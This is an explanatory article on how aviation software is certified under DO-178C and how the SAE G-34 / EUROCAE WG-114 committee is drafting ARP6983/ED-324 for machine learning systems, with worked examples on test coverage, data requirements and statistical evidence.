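# RTCA, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114: setting standards for machine learning in aviation

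## How aircraft software was approved before machine learning

RTCA, EUROCAE and SAE International write technical standards for aviation, some of which manufacturers use to show that an aircraft's software is safe enough to fly. The main standard for software that people write line by line is RTCA's DO-178C, which dates from 2011. In machine learning, a training algorithm instead adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A joint committee of SAE (group G-34) and EUROCAE (working group WG-114) is writing a standard for aircraft systems that contain such models. The new standard has to fit into an approval system developed for conventional software.

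### Standards bodies and regulators

RTCA is a United States organisation whose documents carry "DO" numbers. Its name once stood for Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, but "RTCA" has been the full name since 1991, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of DO-178C. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, publishes "ED" documents, many of which are equivalent to RTCA documents. EUROCAE was founded in 1963, and its ED-12C is equivalent to DO-178C, according to its course description *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*. SAE International is an engineering body with members well beyond aviation. Its "ARP" documents recommend practices, and its "AIR" documents only give information.

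None of the three can impose requirements on manufacturers. That power belongs to regulators, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A standard gains official weight when a regulator names it as a "means of compliance", a method the regulator will accept for showing that an aircraft meets a safety rule.

The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises DO-178C and ED-12C as equivalent texts and as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. A company may propose another method, but if it chooses this one it must follow it in all applicable respects. Under the European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a company that wants to depart from the AMC must show an equivalent level of software safety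 and get EASA's approval for each product. Most of the industry has kept to the standard. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), described compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary route to approval for about two decades.

RTCA issued DO-178C on 13 December 2011, but the FAA did not recognise it until nineteen months later, in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). According to RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026), which lists RTCA documents and the FAA's planned use for each, the FAA will not reference DO-383A, on a radio data link, for now. The FAA still lists the software circular as active.

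### From the aircraft down to the software

Regulators certify a complete aircraft or engine with the software in it, not the software on its own, as Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). The work therefore starts with the aircraft or engine as a whole, well before the code. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the order of the steps.

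Engineers first specify what the aircraft must do and divide those functions among its systems. Safety engineers then follow ARP4761A, SAE's guide to safety assessment. They work out how each function could fail, class each failure condition by severity, from catastrophic down to no safety effect, and set a limit on how often it may occur per flight hour. Next, system engineers follow ARP4754B, SAE's guide to developing aircraft and systems. They choose the architecture, add redundancy and monitors where the safety assessment calls for them, and write the system requirements. They assign each requirement to an "item", a piece of hardware or software with defined boundaries. Software items fall under DO-178C and complex electronic hardware under DO-254, both RTCA documents.

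SAE is thus responsible for system-level guidance and RTCA for item-level guidance. EUROCAE works with both and publishes its own edition of each document: ED-79B for ARP4754B, ED-135 for ARP4761A, ED-12C for DO-178C and ED-80 for DO-254. Regulators accept the system guide much as they accept the software guide, as Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*.

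The development assurance level, or DAL, links the levels. This grade, from A to E, depends on the worst effect a failure could have and determines how much evidence the developer must provide. The highest grade, A, covers catastrophic failures, which could mean multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, according to *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. The figures below come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, a vendor in the field. "With independence" means that someone other than the author of the work has to check it.

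| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Holloway's 2013 paper lists 63 objectives for level C, but the later study with Graydon supports 62 and identifies seven more that level B adds: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether requirements and code are verifiable, and one on test coverage. The biggest step is from D to C, where the detailed design and source code are first checked. The number of objectives barely changes between B and A, and most of the extra effort goes into independent checking.

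The same Rapita page gives a failure rate for each level, such as one in a billion for catastrophic failures. No one can test software to that rate. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not work for software, and that conclusions about software quality are risky unless every possible input is tested. DO-178C instead grades the evidence of how a team built and checked its software.

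### The steps of DO-178C

The standard consists of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence to keep. Only the objectives are binding. Holloway and Graydon point to a clause that lets a developer substitute other activities if the regulator approves.

A project team begins by writing five plans, which cover certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. It asks the regulator to agree to the certification plan.

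The team then writes the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do to satisfy the system requirements assigned to it. Reviewers check that they are accurate, consistent and compliant with those system requirements. Sometimes the team needs a requirement that doesn't follow from any system requirement, for instance because of a design choice. DO-178C calls these "derived requirements", and the team must pass them back to the safety engineers, who look for new hazards.

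From level C upwards, the team refines the high-level requirements into a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. A programmer writes source code to meet them, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that goes into the aircraft's computer.

Verification runs alongside all of this. People review each product against the one above it, and testers run the executable code against the requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs. The team must then show that the tests were thorough enough.

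Configuration management applies in full from level D to level A. Every document, source file and test has a version label, and the team records every change. The team also archives its tools, because a different version of the compiler could produce slightly different code from the same source. Quality assurance staff check that the team followed its plans.

Traceability connects these steps through documented links between each requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. Engineers can follow the links from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented or tested, or work back from the code to find and question any code with no corresponding requirement.

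### An altitude alert, from requirement to test

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning when it climbs above 2,500 feet, and the crew need a button to check that the warning works. The system requirement covers both. The high-level software requirement might read: "The software shall turn the alert on while altitude is greater than 2,500 feet or while the crew press the test button, and off otherwise." A low-level requirement would name the variables, their units and how often the computer evaluates them. The programmer could then write a single line:

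`alert_on := (altitude > 2500) or test_pressed;`

The trace data would connect the system requirement to the high-level requirement, and so on down to this line and the tests below. The testers write those tests from the requirement, not from the code.

| Test | Altitude in feet | Test button | Expected alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,499 | Not pressed | Off |
| 2 | 2,500 | Not pressed | Off |
| 3 | 2,501 | Not pressed | On |
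| 4 | 2,499 | Pressed | On |

The first three altitudes come from an example in the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues. Tests at 25 and 32,000 feet would also turn the alert off and on, but they would still pass if the programmer had typed 5,000 by mistake. Tests just above and just below the limit would catch that error, and the test at exactly 2,500 would catch the use of "greater than or equal to". A further test might use an impossible altitude, such as one from a broken sensor. The requirement above does not cover that case, so the tester would have to send the requirement back to be completed.

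Once the tests have run, the team measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that passing every test is not enough, because requirements may be incomplete or too coarse, and tests derived from them cannot show that the code has no unintended function. If a programmer had left in a line that silences the alert at one altitude, the four tests would probably miss it, but a coverage report would show that the line never ran. The team would then have to add a missing test, write a missing requirement or remove the line. It may not write a test from the code merely to raise the coverage figure, because the expected result of such a test tends to be whatever the code already does.

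The level determines how fine the measure has to be. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and any one of the four tests does this for the alert. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires the whole expression to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Tests 1 and 3 achieve that, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the button and written only `altitude > 2500`.

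Level A closes this gap with modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false element, here either the altitude comparison or the button, and the decision is the whole expression. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Only the altitude condition changes between tests 1 and 3, and only the button changes between tests 1 and 4. The alert changes in both cases. Tests 1, 3 and 4 therefore achieve MC/DC for the line, and test 4 exposes the forgotten button.

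MC/DC is attractive because it reduces the number of tests needed. Trying every combination of *n* conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, whereas MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1. The saving is trivial with two conditions, but Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of level A software from five airborne units in which two expressions had at least 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, all the combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years to run, whereas MC/DC would need a minimum of 37 tests.

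### What the evidence rests on

All of this shows that the software is correct, but not that it is safe. If 2,500 feet was the wrong height for the warning, software that meets every objective will still warn at the wrong height. Holloway states the underlying assumption that confidence in correctness amounts to confidence in safety only if the system engineers have already put the right safety requirements into the software's specification.

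DO-178C also gives few reasons for its objectives. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind it, they often found no explanation, in the standard or its supporting document, of why a given group of objectives should be sufficient. Holloway wrote in 2013 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error, but added that without knowing the reasons for past success, it is hard to predict whether it will continue.

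Designers could write a system requirement for a neural network that uses camera images to warn of a runway ahead, much like the one for the altitude alert. But the network's weights would come from training images rather than from a programmer, so it is unclear what its low-level requirements would be, which of them a single weight would trace back to, or what a reviewer would compare that weight with. MC/DC exercises the decisions in source code, so full coverage may reveal little about a program whose behaviour lies mostly in its weights. Configuration management would presumably have to include the training data, but it is unclear at what level of detail. If testers cannot try every image, they would also have to find a substitute for the two altitudes on either side of 2,500 feet.

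## The joint committee and its 2021 Statement of Concerns

SAE held an expert panel on AI at its Aerospace Standards Summit in October 2018. One speaker at the summit, Mark Roboff of the software company SparkCognition, called certifying "non-deterministic" software the main challenge and proposed treating AI systems more like pilots, as Howard reports in *Unleashing AI in Aviation Will Accelerate Move to Zero-Pilot Cargo and Passenger*. He expected the industry to need five to ten years to work out how to do this.

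The panel led to a proposal for a committee, and on 19 June 2019 SAE International (2019) announced G-34, with Roboff as its chair. EUROCAE announced WG-114 the same day and held its kick-off meeting at the end of August. The two groups then worked as one committee.

SAE wanted the committee to write consensus standards and recommended practices, beginning with systems critical to performing and managing flight. EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019) set four objectives for the group. The group would report within six months on how AI compares with current standards, then publish reports on selecting, implementing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground systems. It would also act as a forum for worldwide adoption and help manufacturers and regulators find "common sense approaches" to certifying software with "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

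That last phrase is misleading for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, because it performs the same arithmetic on the same input every time. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say that the outputs of learned systems are neither random nor unpredictable. The difficulty is that no person wrote the rule that produces them.

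By February 2021 the committee had more than 500 engineers and researchers, according to *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk by two of the committee's co-chairs and a subgroup leader. They came from airlines, from makers of airliners, engines, drones and air taxis, and from the FAA, EASA and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators. NASA, the US Department of Defense and the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol also took part. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, also lists universities among the contributors. Airbus and Thales each supplied a WG-114 co-chair in 2021 and still do, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*.

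RTCA publishes DO-178C, but neither SAE nor EUROCAE mentioned RTCA in the founding announcements. RTCA's Program Management Committee, which approves its documents and special committees, met that September, and RTCA's *Standards Oversight Committee Acts on Safety and Emerging Technologies* (2019) reports no item on AI. Gabreau and colleagues listed thirteen outside groups that had liaisons with the joint committee, none of them an RTCA committee. The published record of the founding does not explain why SAE and EUROCAE led the work themselves.

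### A gap analysis of existing standards

The first report took about 22 months instead of six. SAE issued it on 30 April 2021 as AIR6988, and EUROCAE published it as ER-022. It is usually called the Statement of Concerns.

The official abstract of EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) presents the document as a gap analysis meant to explain why current standards "cannot be reliably used". This wording assumes that they cannot be. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes the task more neutrally, as assessing whether the standards are compatible with typical AI development.

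EUROCAE sells the full text, at €110 for non-members. The public accounts of its contents are the two abstracts, the 2021 talk, the 2025 slides and the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues. According to the talk, the report classifies AI techniques, compares them with the standards, lists areas of concern and possible next steps, and collects use cases for aircraft and air traffic management. The table below combines the standards in the slides with those in the summary.

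| Level | Aircraft | Air traffic management and other ground systems |
|---|---|---|
| System | ARP4754 / ED-79 and ARP4761 / ED-135 | Regulation (EU) 2017/373 |
| Software | DO-178C / ED-12C and its supplements | DO-278A / ED-109A and ED-153 |
| Hardware | DO-254 / ED-80 | DO-254 / ED-80 |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the report concluded that traditional development assurance does not provide adequate confidence for aviation "on its own". Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, summarises the conclusion more bluntly, writing that existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

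European rules require, roughly, that aircraft systems safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable conditions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) anticipates no change to those rules for systems that finish learning before they enter service. But it finds that current standards give too little guidance to show fully that a learned item meets the rules.

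### Requirements written partly as data

The requirement for the altitude alert included a number, but nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising an airport sign in a camera image, because no list of pixel values defines a sign. Developers use machine learning for such tasks, so the training examples they choose determine part of what the system does.

Gabreau and colleagues asked how far datasets should contribute to the specification. If the dataset were the whole specification, a reviewer would have nothing to check it against. A dataset with no pictures of snow would be correct by definition, even if the aircraft had to operate in snow. Engineers therefore need separate written requirements for the data.

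Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, wrote such requirements for a network that finds and classifies airport signs. They asked for images from three American airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for the camera's distance from the sign, its height and its sideways offset. These categories produce 1,296 combinations, none of them at night. A reviewer can check that each category contains images, and the team tagged the image files to link them to the requirements. It is much harder to judge whether the images represent the signs an aircraft will encounter, some of them worn or half hidden. Dmitriev and colleagues note that current practices for checking requirements do not explicitly address data of this size and complexity.

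### Weights that trace to no requirement

Training breaks the traceability that DO-178C requires between requirements and code. The algorithm adjusts a model's weights together to reduce the error over many examples, so one weight can affect many outputs, and its value cannot be traced to a particular requirement.

The source code is no more helpful, because most of it multiplies and adds numbers, and the same lines could run a network that recognises signs or one that predicts fuel use. Cofer (2023), of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, concludes that neither weights nor individual lines of code represent design choices that engineers can trace to specific requirements.

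Working backwards to find unwanted functions also fails. An unwanted behaviour in a network may depend on the same weights as the wanted ones, so there may be no separate piece to find and delete.

### Full coverage that shows little

A network can reach full structural coverage almost immediately. Consider a toy network with one neuron and two inputs:

`score := w1 * x1 + w2 * x2 + b;`

`warn := score > 0;`

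Suppose the right values are w1 = 2, w2 = −1 and b = −1, but poor training data leads to w2 = 5.

| Test | x1 | x2 | Result with w2 = −1 | Result with w2 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Score 1, warning | Score 1, warning |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Score −1, no warning | Score −1, no warning |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Score −2, no warning | Score 4, warning |

Either of the first two tests executes every statement. Together they also achieve decision coverage and MC/DC, the level A measure, because the only decision has a single condition and the tests make it both true and false. Both tests pass even with the wrong weight. The third test would expose the error, but the coverage report gives the team no reason to write it.

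The faulty weight is used in every test, unlike the stray line in the altitude alert. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that in full-sized networks, too, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

### Explainability and unfamiliar inputs

Reviewers cannot judge a table of weights for accuracy and consistency as they would a written design. For instance, a sign classifier might have learned to respond to the grass around the signs in its training images. It would do well on test images with similar grass, and reviewers could not tell from the score that it was relying on the grass.

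Gabreau and colleagues describe the underlying problem as models relying on correlations, whereas an explanation has to identify causes. Someone must also show that the explanation reflects what the model actually did. A pilot or controller, a software developer, a regulator and an accident investigator would each find a different explanation useful.

In *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* (Aviation Week, 2020), G-34 chair Roboff called explainability the central issue but proposed a way around it. Examiners license pilots on the basis of training and a check ride, without inspecting their neurons. Regulators could likewise ask whether a network's training data represent the real world and whether its tests are demanding enough. The analogy is useful but limited, because an examiner can reasonably expect a pilot who recognises a runway in rain to recognise it in light snow, and there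 is much less reason to expect that of a network.

A conventional comparison such as `altitude > 2500` applies to every altitude, including ones that nobody tested. Training constrains a network only through its examples. When an image is unlike any of them, the network still produces an answer in the usual format, and that answer may not show that the input was unfamiliar. Testers also have no boundary values to check, because they do not know where the network's behaviour changes.

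Some applications avoid much of this problem. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked on networks that compress the large tables in an experimental collision-avoidance system. The tables contain the right advice for each listed situation, so the researchers could check a network against every entry. No such table of right answers exists for camera images. The researchers' best designs reproduced at least 97% of the data, and a small lookup table corrected the rest. The combined system was right for every table entry, although this does not by itself prove anything about situations that fall between entries.

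Developers train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on limited avionics hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies, even if the original model was satisfactory. Tests of the original model therefore do not fully cover the version installed on the aircraft.

### A route through the existing standards

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, looked for a way to approve some learned systems while the committee wrote its new standard. They chose level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and reviewed each applicable objective of DO-178C. They also examined DO-331, its supplement on model-based development, along with DO-254 and ARP4754A. The work was an analysis on paper and covered only networks that stop learning before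 they enter service.

In the proposed solution, system engineers train the network and hand it to the software team as a finished design. Programmers then write code to carry out its arithmetic, much as DO-331 already allows for other design models. The written requirements behind the network count as high-level software requirements, and the network itself as low-level requirements.

From level C upwards, the team would have to trace those low-level requirements, review them and show that tests cover them. The authors consider tracing and test coverage unachievable for a trained network, and most of the review infeasible by traditional methods. At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, but the team still has to review the written requirements, test the executable code against them, and check that the code works on the target computer. The authors conclude that standard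 methods can meet every applicable level D objective.

This qualifies the Statement of Concerns but does not refute it. The gaps remain, but the existing standard has no requirements concerning them at the lowest level that carries any objectives. Where it does have such requirements, the paper reports the same obstacles as the committee.

The result also depends on a classification that a regulator might dispute. DO-178C has rules for "parameter data items", files that change what software does without changing its code. Weights seem to fit that description. If they counted as parameter data, the team would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them, even at level D. The paper judges this impossible for a large network, so it does not treat weights that way. Its approach also puts training under ARP4754A, which, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is one of the standards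 the committee found unsuited to data-based specifications.

The team then tried the method on a version of the sign classifier that advises the pilot, who remains in charge. Schumann presented the results to WG-114 in March 2022. The slides, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, report 99% precision on an independent test set, above the required 95%, and describe all level D objectives as "satisfied or justified". Most of the images came from a flight simulator, and real images made up a fifth of the test set.

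The FAA has since agreed on a method for approving a level D network, but it asked for more than the DO-178C objectives. Collins Aerospace had developed the small network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results. The FAA and Collins recorded the method in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions case by case. The agreement shows that a company can get a learned function through the existing approval process at level D, though with new kinds of evidence.

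For level C, Dmitriev and colleagues changed the design of the sign classifier. They added a second network with a different architecture, trained on images from a different simulator, and had different people develop it in another programming language. A monitor compares the two results and blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the positions they give for it are too far apart. They argue that, with this protection, each network needs to meet only level D for the whole system to meet level C.

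The argument requires the two networks to make different mistakes, so the team kept their data separate. The monitor is also fairly tolerant, accepting two positions if the area the boxes share is at least 32% of the area they cover together. The team chose that figure to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so it does not show how large a position error would be safe.

In a 2026 review of the field, Christensen and colleagues found that researchers had shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, but considered the standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

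## The draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324, 2021 to 2026

The joint committee's standard for machine learning systems, ARP6983 / ED-324, is still a draft. Its first issue would cover systems only up to level C, roughly the highest level at which Christensen and colleagues found conventional assurance workable. The committee proposes a separate development process for the data and the model, after which the finished model would be handled under DO-178C and DO-254.

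### Drafting and delays

The project began as AS6983, the number given in StandICT.eu's standards catalogue entry, *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. SAE uses "AS", for Aerospace Standard, for documents that set specific requirements, whereas an ARP recommends a way of working. By December 2023 the committee was calling the draft ARP6983. SAE does not appear to have explained the change, and its practical effect is probably small. The Air Current, an aviation news service, notes in its glossary that regulators already accept two other ARPs, ARP4754 and ARP4761, as means of compliance.

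The title has changed more often than the number.

| Where and when | Title |
|---|---|
| Early drafts, until at least June 2024 | Process Standard for Development and Certification/Approval of Aeronautical Safety-Related Products Implementing AI |
| EUROCAE's consultation, August 2025 | Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI |
| The committee's slides, August 2025 | Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment Implemented with Machine Learning |
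| EUROCAE's web page, October 2026 | Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning |

The newer titles are more accurate, because the draft leaves out most kinds of AI. The word "Considerations" need not suggest a weak standard, since DO-178C is called *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Both the old and new titles are still in use. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) uses the one from the consultation.

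In December 2023 the committee met in Brazil to work on Draft 5B, with about 40 members in the room and more than 100 online. SAE Update (2024), the organisation's magazine, reported "excellent progress" over the previous few years in resolving conflicting views. A year after the meeting, the committee published its second report, a taxonomy numbered AIR6987 by SAE and ER-027 by EUROCAE. It gives engineers a shared vocabulary by classifying AI techniques for aircraft and air traffic systems, and EUROCAE (2024) promised continuous updates. According to SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), the 25-page document is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations, so engineers cannot use it to show that a system is safe.

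SAE's first ballot on the standard closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was still working through them in August, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. Comments can range from spelling corrections to objections in principle, so the total alone does not measure opposition. On 1 August EUROCAE opened the draft to outside reviewers until mid-September, as it announced in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

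Publication has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. By August 2025 the target was June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. That date may be only a placeholder for the end of the year, since the same page dates the Statement of Concerns to 31 December 2020, four months before it came out.

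Neither organisation appears to have announced the result of the second ballot or the publication of the standard. Meanwhile, engineers rely on the consultation text, which *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cited as late as August.

### What Draft 7 covers

The committee's August 2025 slides describe Draft 7, which may have changed since. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Training must finish before the model enters service, and the weights then stay fixed. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and to air traffic management and other ground systems.

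The draft can be used up to DAL C for aircraft, and up to AL 3 or SWAL 2 on the ground. AL (assurance level) is the six-step scale in DO-278A / ED-109A, the ground counterpart of DO-178C. SWAL (software assurance level) is the four-step scale in ED-153, a European standard for air navigation software. Level 1 is the strictest on both. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the draft if the assessment requires a stricter level.

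The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B, and the limit also reflects this.

Draft 7 leaves out information security and human factors. A team would have to look elsewhere for guidance on protecting its training images from tampering or helping a pilot notice when a model is wrong.

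### The machine learning constituent

The draft adds a layer called the machine learning constituent, or MLC, between the system and its items. An MLC consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". It has to include the processing because a model's results depend on it. If a camera image is shrunk differently on the aircraft than it was during training, even a good model may produce wrong results.

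An MLC can contain several items, such as a chip that prepares images and a separate program that runs the network, or it can be part of a single item, such as a display program that combines the network with ordinary code. This affects where engineers check the finished model, because they must assemble separate items at system level but combine the parts of a single program within the software.

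### A runway detector, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with work going down one side from requirements to code and up the other through testing. The draft puts two Vs side by side to make a W. In the first V, the team specifies, trains and verifies a model. In the second, it implements the model on the aircraft's computer and verifies the result. The table shows which document guides each stage of development for an aircraft.

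| Stage | Main results | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| System and safety | Level, performance requirements, operating conditions | ARP4754B, ARP4761A, with additions from the draft |
| MLC requirements | Requirements for the model and its data processing | ARP6983 / ED-324 |
| Data, training and verification | Datasets, trained model, test results, model description | ARP6983 / ED-324 |
| Implementation | Code and electronic hardware | DO-178C, DO-254 |
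| Integration | Evidence that the installed model behaves like the trained one, then system tests | ARP6983 / ED-324, ARP4754B |

Suppose a camera system marks the four corners of the runway on the pilots' display during an approach. The safety engineers class misplaced marks as a major failure, because they would add to the pilots' workload but the pilots could still see the real runway. The system therefore needs level C. If the autopilot steered by the same marks in fog, a failure could be catastrophic and the team could not use the draft standard.

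The system engineers next define the operating environment and the performance requirements. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), a video series by committee members, lists both among the draft's topics. The engineers specify daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, and snow-free paved runways at least 30 metres wide. All four corners must stay within 12 pixels of their true positions throughout at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches. Ordinary software can hide the outline at night, but snow needs another safeguard, perhaps an instruction to the pilots to switch the function off.

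The team must then restate these conditions in terms of the model's input, which is pixels. Belcaid and colleagues used an interim version of the draft to do this for a ground system that detects intruding drones. Their system-level conditions included the type of drone, its size in metres and the time of day. For the MLC they specified the drone's size in pixels, its position in the image and the average brightness. The runway team would similarly state how large the runway may appear in the image and where.

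The team can check its data against these conditions. When Belcaid and colleagues did so, they found that 70% of the drones were in a narrow area at the centre of the image, although their conditions called for an even spread. A network trained on those images might have learned to expect drones only in the middle. The researchers cropped and recombined images to move the drones around, and varied the brightness and backgrounds. The final dataset was more than three times as large as the original.

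Runway images could have the same fault. In a crosswind, an aircraft points its nose partly into the wind, so the runway appears to one side. Images collected on calm days would not show this. Cropping them could move the runway to one side, but it could not add a runway surface or a kind of haze that no camera had recorded.

The team divides the images into three sets: one to train the model, one to compare and tune versions of it, and one for the final test. It should keep all the images from the same approach in one set, or the test will contain near copies of images already used to train or tune the model. Machine learning engineers call the tuning set "validation" data, but in the draft, validation means checking that the requirements and architecture of the MLC are correct and complete. For example, a reviewer might notice that no requirement covers airports with two parallel runways.

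In verification, the team then checks the datasets, the data processing and the trained model against their requirements. Suppose the team tests the model on 3,000 approaches and the worst corner error is 9 pixels, so no approach fails. The "rule of three", a general statistical rule that the draft does not require, gives an idea of how much this proves.

If each approach fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 3,000 approaches therefore support a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If one approach had failed, the team would have needed about 4,750 to support the same limit. Supporting a limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 approaches without a failure.

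The approaches must also be independent of one another and resemble those the aircraft will fly. Three thousand frames from one landing are closer to one trial than to 3,000 trials. Belcaid and colleagues make the same point about images of a single drone intrusion. The team also cannot retrain the model on a failed test case and then count the same test set as fresh evidence.

The draft covers formal methods as well as sampling, according to another episode of the EUROCAE series. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a model has a given property, for example that its output stays within certain bounds for a defined range of inputs.

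### Handing the model to DO-178C

The draft calls for a model description to guide the conversion from training software to avionics. It sets out the network's operations, their order and the final weights. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the bridge between the two Vs. The description leaves out anything that matters only in training, and it has to be complete and unambiguous enough to serve as the specification for the implementation.

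Programmers then write or generate code from the description under DO-178C, and if the network runs on a custom chip, the chip comes under DO-254. Both standards apply unchanged. Engineers can now trace each weight in the code to the model description, but still not to a requirement such as the 12-pixel limit. Structural coverage also reveals little about the weights, so the evidence from the first V has to make up for both gaps.

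The team must also show that the installed model still behaves like the trained one. It could repeat every test on the aircraft's computer, or reproduce the training software's results bit for bit, which Valot and colleagues consider very costly. They propose reserving part of the permitted error for the conversion. The runway model had a worst error of 9 pixels against a limit of 12, which leaves 3:

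error of installed model ≤ error of trained model + difference between the two models ≤ 9 + 3 = 12 pixels

If the two versions never differ by more than 3 pixels on the test images, the installed model also meets the limit on those images. The engineers don't need to know where the runway really was, because they only compare the two versions' outputs.

Valot and colleagues tried the method on industrial models, one of which had a permitted difference of 0.008. A version of that model using 32-bit numbers on an embedded processor differed from the original by at most 0.0000007. A version using 12-bit whole numbers on a desktop-type processor differed by up to 0.02 and failed. They measured these differences on test inputs and did not prove a limit for all inputs. They acknowledge that a test set designed to judge the model may not be the best one for checking its implementation.

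Bezzecchi and colleagues say that engineers can check this fidelity only after the individual items are put together. The chip that prepares the runway images and the program that runs the network might each meet their own requirements, but small rounding differences in both could combine to move a corner too far. After this check, the detector goes through the usual system tests.

### Process assurance and performance assurance

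Some specialists want to assess a trained model less by how the team did its work, which is the kind of evidence DO-178C uses, and more by how well the finished product performs. At an RTCA workshop in November 2023, Kim Wasson of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation called these approaches process assurance and performance assurance.

According to RTCA (2023), Wasson linked process assurance to control of development and quality. For performance assurance, Wasson called for refined requirements for machine learning, robust validation, explicit reasons and a validated body of knowledge. Wasson also wanted the industry to agree on a minimal interface for learned items and to form a group to work on performance problems before standards were written.

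The argument is persuasive because reviewers cannot check weights as they check code, so a well-run training process is weaker evidence of a good result than a well-run programming process is. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA, which thinks the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed product. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them. Examples include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

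The committee's August 2025 slides, prepared for an FAA meeting, describe a draft that combines objectives controlling development with "a performance-based approach". The committee's reason for this approach is that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In the slides, the committee also dropped "process standard" from the title. Both may have been responses to the FAA's concern, though the committee has not said so.

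The word "synonymous" is too strong. The runway detector could meet its limit of one failure in 1,000 and still fail on every approach to one small airport with unusual markings. An airport-by-airport review of the data would be more likely than the overall score to reveal this. Testing also becomes impractical as the permitted failure rate falls, so performance results alone could hardly support a move to levels A and B. But even perfect records of the data and training would not show that the corners are within 12 pixels.

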